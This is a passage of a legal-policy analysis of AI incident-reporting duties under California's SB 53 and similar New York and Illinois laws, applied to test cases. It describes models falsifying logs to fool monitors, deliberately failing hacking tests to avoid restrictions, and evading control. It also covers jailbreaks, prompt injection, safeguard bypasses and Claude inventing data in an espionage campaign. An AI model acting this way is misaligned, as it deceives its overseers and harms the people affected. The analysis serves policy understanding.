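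He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supported a system for reporting adverse events and stressed the need to understand "harms that arise in practice" as people adopt AI models widely. Reports on jailbreaks that have hurt nobody are less necessary for a system with that purpose, which may help explain why Wiener's next bill was so different.

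That bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. The table compares the two older bills with the July 2025 version of SB 53, as described in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and with the version Newsom signed.

| Event | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE bill (June 2025) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
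| Theft of weights | If it raises the risk of critical harm | If it is evidence of a raised risk | Always | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| Critical failure of controls | If it raises the risk | If it is evidence of a raised risk | No | No |
| Unauthorized use | If it causes or enables critical harm | If it is evidence of a raised risk | No | No |
| Model acting on its own | If it raises the risk | If it is evidence of a raised risk | If loss of control causes death, injury or financial damage | If loss of control causes death or bodily injury |
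| Model deceiving its developer | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Outside a test for deception | Outside such a test, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By July, the draft no longer covered failed controls or unauthorized use, but it still covered any theft of a large developer's model weights, even if the thieves never used them.

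In September legislators narrowed the bill again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that they did so "to address opposition concerns". It said one change limited some incident categories to those "that actually result in harm", but gave no separate reason for that change. The committee also printed a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote in response to the amended bill. They complained that it singled out large companies, that hackers might obtain confidential submissions, and that a developer might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for a report.

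The same round of amendments dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people to more than 50.

The final definition fits the law's stated purposes poorly. The committee hoped that reporting would help people identify and reduce potential harms before they became catastrophes. The California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But discovering a dangerous capability is not in itself a reportable event. New York later adopted California's four categories, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

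### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to one of these outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
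- over $1 billion in lost or damaged property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
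- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

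A few wording changes after July made the definition much narrower. The draft covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final text, the model must carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight, so a model that writes malware for a human hacker doesn't meet that condition. The draft also counted the total damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final text dropped those words, so a gang that stole $20 million from each of 100 companies in separate attacks would probably not reach $1 billion in any one incident.

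### Harm from stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control

The first category covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems. Using a chatbot does not give someone access to its weights, so this category concerns intruders and disloyal staff.

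A single injury is enough, and it needn't be serious. But a theft isn't reportable under this category until it leads to an injury, and the developer may never learn of one, since the thieves have no reason to tell it. The stolen weights in the test case don't qualify because nobody has traced an injury to them. The July draft would have required a report within 15 days of the developer discovering the theft, whether or not anyone was hurt.

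The second category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The most natural reading is that such a risk materializes when the catastrophe happens, and the act defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model helps someone make and release a pathogen, but doctors contain the outbreak after three deaths. The developer would have good grounds for not reporting those deaths under this category. However, one could argue that the risk materialized when the pathogen was released, and that "harm" has no minimum. The act requires courts to construe it liberally, which supports this argument.

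Another difficulty is that the act defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable". Read literally, the second category would therefore exclude a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, even though a government would want to hear about just this kind of event.

The third category is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act does not define loss of control or specify whether the developer or the user must lose it. An AI agent that ignored a command to stop and opened a valve, injuring a worker, would probably qualify. If the agent had instead wiped a company's records, the incident would not qualify, because legislators removed financial damage from this category after July.

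### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It has six conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

1. A frontier model does the deceiving. A user who tricks the model, as in a jailbreak, does not count.
2. The model uses "deceptive techniques". The act doesn't define these, but false entries in a log would be a clear example. Disobeying an instruction openly would not.
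3. The model deceives its frontier developer. Misleading a customer is not enough.
4. The deception is "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The wording suggests that the deception must be directed at the controls, but not clearly that it must succeed.
5. The deception takes place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a developer builds a test to see whether its model will lie to a monitor, and the model does, there is nothing to report. A test of some other ability, such as hacking, does not fall under this exception merely because it is a test.
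6. The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Legislators added this condition after July.

The sixth condition gives the developer the most room to decide against a report. Suppose a coding agent inside the company falsifies a log so that a monitor won't flag a shortcut it has taken. This could well meet the first five conditions, but the developer might still regard it as minor cheating unrelated to mass casualties. A critic could answer that an agent able to deceive its monitor once could do so again when far more was at stake. The act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, and at first only the developer may have the evidence to judge it.

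This condition resembles the RAISE bill's "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", but SB 53 applies it only to deception by the model, while the RAISE bill also applied it to failed controls and unauthorized use by people.

### A wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 also added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, with a second definition of "critical safety incident". This definition, in section 1107 as published on FindLaw, has the same four categories but covers all foundation models, not only frontier models. Its category for model weights is also wider, because it includes unauthorized access that results in lost or damaged property.

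The Labor Code uses the term to determine which employees the new provisions protect, not to expand what developers must report. It covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who protects model weights from theft can therefore be a "covered employee" even if the likely harm is purely financial. So can someone who manages such risks for a model below the computing threshold, if the employer is a frontier developer.

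These employees may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's rules on transparency and reporting. They may disclose it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

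Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and use them to steal $5 million, but injure nobody. The developer can keep quiet without violating the reporting rule, so the engineer has no violation of that rule to disclose. But a large frontier developer must also follow its own published safety framework, which has to describe how it secures unreleased weights. If the thieves succeeded because the developer had ignored its framework, the engineer could report that to the Attorney General, and the developer could not lawfully retaliate.

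The July draft also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that these provisions therefore do not protect outside testers and auditors, although they may be the first to see a model deceive its developer.

### Who has to report

Frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, must report to the California Office of Emergency Services. A business that only uses such a model does not have to report, though any member of the public may.

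Both small and large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty under the act, of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million, for example, faces no fine under the act if it fails to report an incident.

The incident must also involve a frontier model, so a company that has trained one doesn't have to report incidents involving only its smaller models. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other foundation models. But all four categories of incident refer to frontier models, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer reporting voluntarily would have to apply them by analogy.

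### How the act counts computing power

A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer must count the operations used in the original training run and in later changes to the model, including fine-tuning (further training, often on more specialized data) and reinforcement learning (training through rewards). A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run is therefore below the threshold, but a later version becomes a frontier model if the developer uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

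The rule is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The total exceeds the threshold, but the second company did less than a fifth of the training and could dispute that it is a frontier developer. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

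SB 53 also has no special rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The RAISE bill would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. SB 53 covers such a model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, even if its abilities closely match those of the larger model.

### Frontier models below the threshold

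The threshold of 10^26 operations now excludes many of the models it was meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California also counts training done after the original run, but this does not bring these models above the threshold. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its figures already include reinforcement learning and other later training.

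Anthropic did not say which models were below the threshold. A reply to backslashN's post suggested that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must report incidents involving those models, but not most of its other 2026 releases. Other leading developers generally keep their computing figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their models the act covers.

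Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also said relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

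Legislators had expected the threshold to become outdated. They warned in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and require another law, but they did not mention that leading developers' best models might need less computing than the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its default threshold for models that pose systemic risk, but lets the regulator consider other measures, such as a model's capabilities and number of users.

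California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have changed the threshold by regulation.

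## Jailbreaks, bypasses and dangerous capabilities under the California definition

On the facts given, the developer would not have to report any of the first five test cases to California. (The sixth, in which a model escaped a test, closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, covered later.) Three of SB 53's four categories apply only if there is an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer. The table lists the closest category for each case, what is missing, and a change in the facts that would probably make the case reportable.

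| Test case | Closest category | What is missing | Change that would require a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately reported jailbreak | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Any harm | Someone uses the method to make and release a pathogen that kills 60 people |
| Jailbreak used by criminals | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Over $1 billion in damage, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight | The model attacks a payment network unsupervised and does $1.5 billion of damage |
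| Data leak by prompt injection | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Hidden instructions make a hospital's assistant change a prescription, and a patient falls ill |
| Stolen weights | Unauthorized access to weights | Death or bodily injury | Someone uses the stolen copy in an attack that injures one person |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Model deceiving its developer | Deception | The model deliberately fails the hacking test to avoid restrictions |

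The criminals in the second case took $20 million, 2% of the damage threshold, from a dozen companies. Even a larger theft might not have met the definition, because the gang was directing the model. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the act excludes any cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, whatever its scale. That conclusion may be slightly too broad. The act excludes attacks with meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it might not exclude an attack in which a gang named a target and then left the model alone.

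The last case could be reportable even if no one is harmed. A model that hides its hacking ability from its testers is deceiving its developer, and the exception for deception tests does not cover a hacking test. The developer could still dispute that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but that would be hard if the model could use the hidden ability to shut down a power grid.

### Who deceives whom in a jailbreak

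In many jailbreaks, a user deceives the model. SB 53's deception category does not apply to these cases because it covers a model deceiving its developer. In a typical jailbreak the model hides nothing from the developer, whose staff can read the whole conversation in the logs.

Some jailbreaks are harder to classify. For example, a user might persuade the model to disguise its answers so that the developer's filter doesn't recognize them. The model's output would then defeat the developer's monitoring, and the act doesn't require the model to have done this on its own initiative. The developer could argue that the user deceived the developer and the model only followed instructions. The state would have a reasonable argument that the developer must file a report if the disguised answer was a working method for making a nerve agent, but not if the user had obtained the same answer undisguised.

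### When a jailbreak leads to a death

Suppose the criminals' attack shut down a hospital's computers and one patient died. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but it is enough for the loss-of-control category. The state's best argument would therefore be that the developer had lost control of its model, because it had trained the model to refuse such requests and the criminals made it comply.

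This argument would probably fail. In the act's findings, the California Legislature listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as separate dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The gang could at least direct the model reliably. A prompt injection fits the category better, because the model follows an outsider's instructions against the wishes of both its user and its developer.

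SB 53 also has a 24-hour reporting rule, but it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer's staff saw that a user had jailbroken the model and was about to release a nerve agent, the act would probably not require them to tell the police, because no critical safety incident would have happened yet. The Institute for Law & AI similarly expects the rule to apply mainly when an incident has already done harm and more is imminent, with deception by the model as the one exception.

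### A bypass and a jailbreak in 2026

In April 2026 Reuters reported that unauthorized users had gained access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), they got in through an outside vendor's environment, and Anthropic revoked their access. The users bypassed a safeguard without a jailbreak, but SB 53's first category did not cover the incident because the reports described people using the model, not copying or altering its weights, and mentioned no injuries.

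A jailbreak two months later had much larger consequences. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

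An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

SB 53 did not require a report of this jailbreak, because nobody was known to have been hurt. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. That argument would not have helped Anthropic much under SB 53 if the jailbreak had led to a catastrophe, because the act's exception for public information does not cover information available only from other foundation models.

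### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into other organizations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them and stole data. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

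No incident-reporting law covered in the earlier sections required Anthropic to report the campaign. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic nevertheless banned the accounts, notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities, all within about ten days of starting its investigation. It described the campaign publicly in November.

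SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report even if it had been in force. Anthropic reported no deaths and put no figure on the losses. The damage would have had to exceed $1 billion in a single incident, and each break-in might count separately. Stolen secrets could count as intangible property, but a copy would be hard to value when the owner still has the original.

The amount of human involvement is more debatable. According to Anthropic's full report, people approved each move from reconnaissance to an active break-in and decided what data to take. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. The state could argue that such brief checks were not "meaningful" oversight. Still, the operators chose the targets and could have stopped an attack at each approval, so the developer would have the better argument.

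The deception category would not have applied either, because Claude was not deceiving Anthropic. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of its work, and Claude gave them false information by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data.

It is also unclear whether the campaign involved a frontier model, because Anthropic did not say how much computing power it used to train the model. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers.

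The organizations the group broke into may have had their own reporting duties under state breach laws, New York's Part 500 or the SEC's disclosure rule, though not yet under CIRCIA. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell which duties applied. A victim that hadn't noticed the intrusion may have learned of it only because Anthropic chose to notify that organization.

### Where a dangerous capability comes to light

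A developer does not have to report a dangerous capability as an incident, but SB 53 may require it to disclose the danger in other ways.

Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must comply with its framework, but the framework need not say which models have reached a threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach its "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

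The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a developer can hire a firm to test a model's hacking capabilities without having to publish a report.

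Under the third route, which is confidential, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers submit them through the same online portal as incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

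In the dangerous-capability test case, the state could learn of the capability before release only from the internal-use summary, which might come late or not at all. If the developer had sent a summary on 1 March and its testers discovered the capability on 2 March, the next summary would not be due until 1 June. The act doesn't define "internal use", so if employees only tested the model and never used it in their work, the developer could argue that there was no such use to assess.

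In the meantime, SB 53 would still forbid the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee covered by the whistleblower provisions could also warn the Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes this arrangement because it relies on a loosely defined group of employees to disclose such dangers and places no duty on the company to do so.

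Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two internal models, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and meant only for internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that the developer never deploys. For an undeployed frontier model, the confidential summary is the only one of the three documents that must cover the model's particular risks.

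### Claude Mythos and the timing of disclosure

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, internally on 24 February 2026 and found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities with it, many of them critical. On 7 April the company announced the model, with a report on its capabilities and an assessment of the risks it could pose inside an organization that used it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the capability report ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it had not made commercially available.

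A summary to the state could have come after the public announcement. If Anthropic was following the default schedule, had sent its previous summary on 23 February and finished assessing Mythos the next day, its next summary would have been due on 23 May, more than six weeks after the announcement.

Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this access already counted as public deployment under the company's voluntary safety policy, so the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks sooner.

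SB 53 raises a similar question, assuming that Mythos is a frontier model. If the partners were using Mythos mainly to find flaws in their own software, Anthropic had deployed it under the law and owed a transparency report when they got access. If they were mainly helping Anthropic evaluate it, no report was due yet. Anthropic called the early arrangement a "limited research access program", which could describe either use.

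On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES, warned public agencies that Mythos-like abilities could leave them less time to fix vulnerabilities. Its bulletin cited Anthropic's published material, two security companies and Reuters. These citations don't show whether Cal OES had received a confidential summary, because it could not easily have quoted one in a public bulletin.

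### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. By 1 September it had more evidence and had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

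A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In one evaluation, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI's "Critical" label describes what a model could do, whereas a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is something that has happened. The August finding therefore did not start the act's 15-day reporting deadline, and OpenAI announced it voluntarily. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and said it would limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at release, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)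 reported. OpenAI also promised further test results in the report accompanying the release.

The finding still had legal consequences, because the same threshold is the highest cyber tier in the framework OpenAI published under SB 53. OpenAI says in the framework that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only for risks from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions circumvented oversight as one example. The risk that an OpenAI employee might misuse Astra to attack a power grid would be a risk from internal use, but it appears to fall outside the scope OpenAI describes.

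### How developers identify and escalate incidents

A large developer's framework must also describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 does. The process has roughly four steps:

1. OpenAI learns of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press.
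2. Staff assess whether it qualifies as a safety incident under the plan, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams.
3. A response team investigates the cause, scope and impact, and contains the problem if necessary.
4. OpenAI analyzes whether any law requires a report and, if so, files one within the deadline.

The description does not mention jailbreaks. A serious jailbreak could go through the first three steps as a possible safety incident, but at the fourth step OpenAI would apply SB 53's definition and usually find that no report is due.

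*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, Anthropic's December 2025 announcement, says the company's framework covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. The announcement does not mention jailbreaks. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks by email and through bug bounties, and its employees have an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no published incident-reporting framework at Google DeepMind, though it quoted a passage on notifying governments from the company's safety framework.

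Developers have begun to build a separate process for jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

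Anthropic said it would immediately start deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks and notify "appropriate government counterparts" in Washington about significant ones. OpenAI said in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

The universal jailbreak in the test case would score high on the number of tasks and, as long as the researcher kept it secret, low on how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic had received that report and judged the jailbreak significant, it would have had to tell the federal government under its pledge, but it would not have had to tell Cal OES.

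## New York, Illinois and when an outside report starts the clock

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will have to report incidents to New York and Illinois as well as California. The two new laws use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so they will not make ordinary jailbreaks reportable. But they require a report within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, so a developer needs to know exactly when the 72 hours start. That is hardest to determine when the developer learns of a problem in stages, beginning with an email from a researcher.

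### How New York came to use California's definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE bill in December 2025, although she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the earlier text. Under the bill passed in June 2025, a serious jailbreak would probably have been reportable as evidence of increased risk. The new text uses California's four categories instead.

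Articles about the older version can therefore mislead. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for instance, lists failed safeguards and the release of model weights among the reportable incidents, which was correct for the 2025 text but not for the law that takes effect in January.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor. No other state requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reporting is not delayed, so for a year Illinois will require developers to report incidents without requiring a written plan for identifying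 them. California and New York will already require that plan from large developers.

### The weights category in all three states

Law firms treat the three definitions as nearly interchangeable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's act "closely tracks" the definitions in the other two laws. The category for model weights is most worth checking, because earlier drafts in California and New York could have covered thefts that hurt nobody.

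In California's final text, this category covers unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). The final texts in New York (S. 8828) and Illinois (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same words.

The wider definition in California's Labor Code, available on FindLaw, applies only to whistleblower protection, so someone comparing the states could easily use the wrong California text. Illinois also protects whistleblowers but uses one definition throughout. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*).

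Since the definitions match California's, on the facts given the developer would not have to report any of the first five test cases to New York or Illinois either.

### Where the duties differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did | learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
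| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Incidents in models below the computing threshold | Voluntary reports encouraged | Not mentioned | Voluntary reports encouraged |

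New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit. A popular chatbot will have users in New York, so the limit matters mainly for models that a developer keeps in-house outside the state. None of the three acts requires the harm to happen in its own state. If a frontier model injured a worker in Ohio, the developer could owe reports to California, New York and Illinois.

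New York and Illinois also adopted California's requirement for confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally due every three months. In California, a developer can change the schedule just by giving written notice. In New York, the office must agree to the new schedule, so it could refuse one that would delay news of a dangerous capability until after the model's release. Illinois's wording also refers to the agency's agreement.

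New York's office may also adopt rules "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency in charge has no broad rulemaking power. The New York office could define by rule when a developer has learned enough to start the clock. It might even try to require reports of serious jailbreaks, although a developer could object that legislators had removed safeguard failures from the law only months earlier.

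Each state can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own. The standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA would probably fail the second condition, because Congress wrote it to deal with cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits. In New York, a developer that followed the federal standard would have to send the office a copy of each federal report when it sent the original.

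### Discovery, determination and reasonable belief

None of the three acts defines the words that start its clock. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text on Counsel Stack. This could mean learning of the event or realizing that it fits one of the four categories. If a developer hears on 1 March that its AI agent has injured someone, and its lawyers conclude on 10 March that this was a loss of control, the report would be due on 16 March under the first reading and 25 March under the second. The first reading is more natural, since people usually discover events and then classify them.

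New York's act requires a developer to report within 72 hours "from a determination" that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The act joins these two starting points with "or" and does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. A developer that had the facts on Monday and made its determination on Friday could argue that its report was due the following Monday.

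The state would reply that the report was due on Thursday, because otherwise a developer could extend its deadline by putting off the determination, and the words about reasonable belief would have no effect. The state's reading fits the act's findings better, which describe timely reporting as essential to keeping the authorities promptly informed. Illinois avoids the dispute by leaving out the determination.

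Banking law shows how much the wording of a reporting deadline can matter. The federal agencies first proposed starting a bank's 36 hours when it believed in good faith that a notification incident had occurred. Commenters found this too subjective, so the final rule starts the clock when the bank determines that one has occurred. The agencies accepted that a bank would need reasonable time to decide.

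Under New York's Part 500, the clock also starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred. The department that enforces Part 500 will run the state's frontier AI law too, but legislators included a reference to "reasonable belief" in the AI law, which Part 500 lacks. That suggests they wanted the clock to start earlier for AI developers than for banks.

CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA is a closer guide to what "reasonable belief" might mean. CISA would allow a company some preliminary analysis before the 72 hours began, but expected this to take hours, not days, in most cases. It expected technical experts rather than executives to form the belief. The proposal doesn't bind New York or Illinois. Still, a developer that had strong evidence of an injury and spent two weeks confirming every detail would struggle to show that it had only just formed a reasonable belief.

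Under the wording in New York and Illinois, the start of the clock also depends on what the developer has learned rather than what anyone there has concluded. If an employee reads a credible account of a reportable injury and fails to see its importance, the company may already have the facts needed to start the clock.

### What the developer has learned when the email arrives

If a researcher emails a developer a working jailbreak and nothing else, no reporting clock starts in any of the three states. The developer has learned of a weakness and of the researcher's own test, which hurt nobody, and neither is a critical safety incident. The clock also does not start when the developer's staff reproduce the jailbreak, because this confirms the flaw without showing that it has harmed anyone.

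The answer can change if the email contains more. If the researcher adds that criminals are trading the method on a forum, the developer has learned of likely misuse but still not of harm. If the researcher attaches a police report about an agent that ignored its operator's commands and injured someone, the developer may have enough evidence for a reasonable belief. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois could then start when an employee reads the email. An anonymous message making the same claim without evidence probably wouldn't be enough.

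An email reporting that a model deceived its developer could start the clock even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a researcher using a frontier model for ordinary programming notices that it has falsified logs its developer relies on for monitoring, and sends the developer the records. Those records may show that an incident has occurred. The developer would have to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and in Illinois it could not wait until it was certain. If the researcher had instead designed a test to make the model deceive its developer, the exception for such evaluations would probably apply, because the acts do not specify who must run them.

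Under California's breach law, a warning from another company can start the clock, but SB 53 mentions only discovery. Even under breach laws, companies might not treat a warning as discovery. OneDigital, for example, dated its discovery four months after Salesforce's warning. An AI developer could likewise argue that a researcher's email only gave it a reason to investigate, and that it discovered the incident when the investigation confirmed it.

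### Whose knowledge counts

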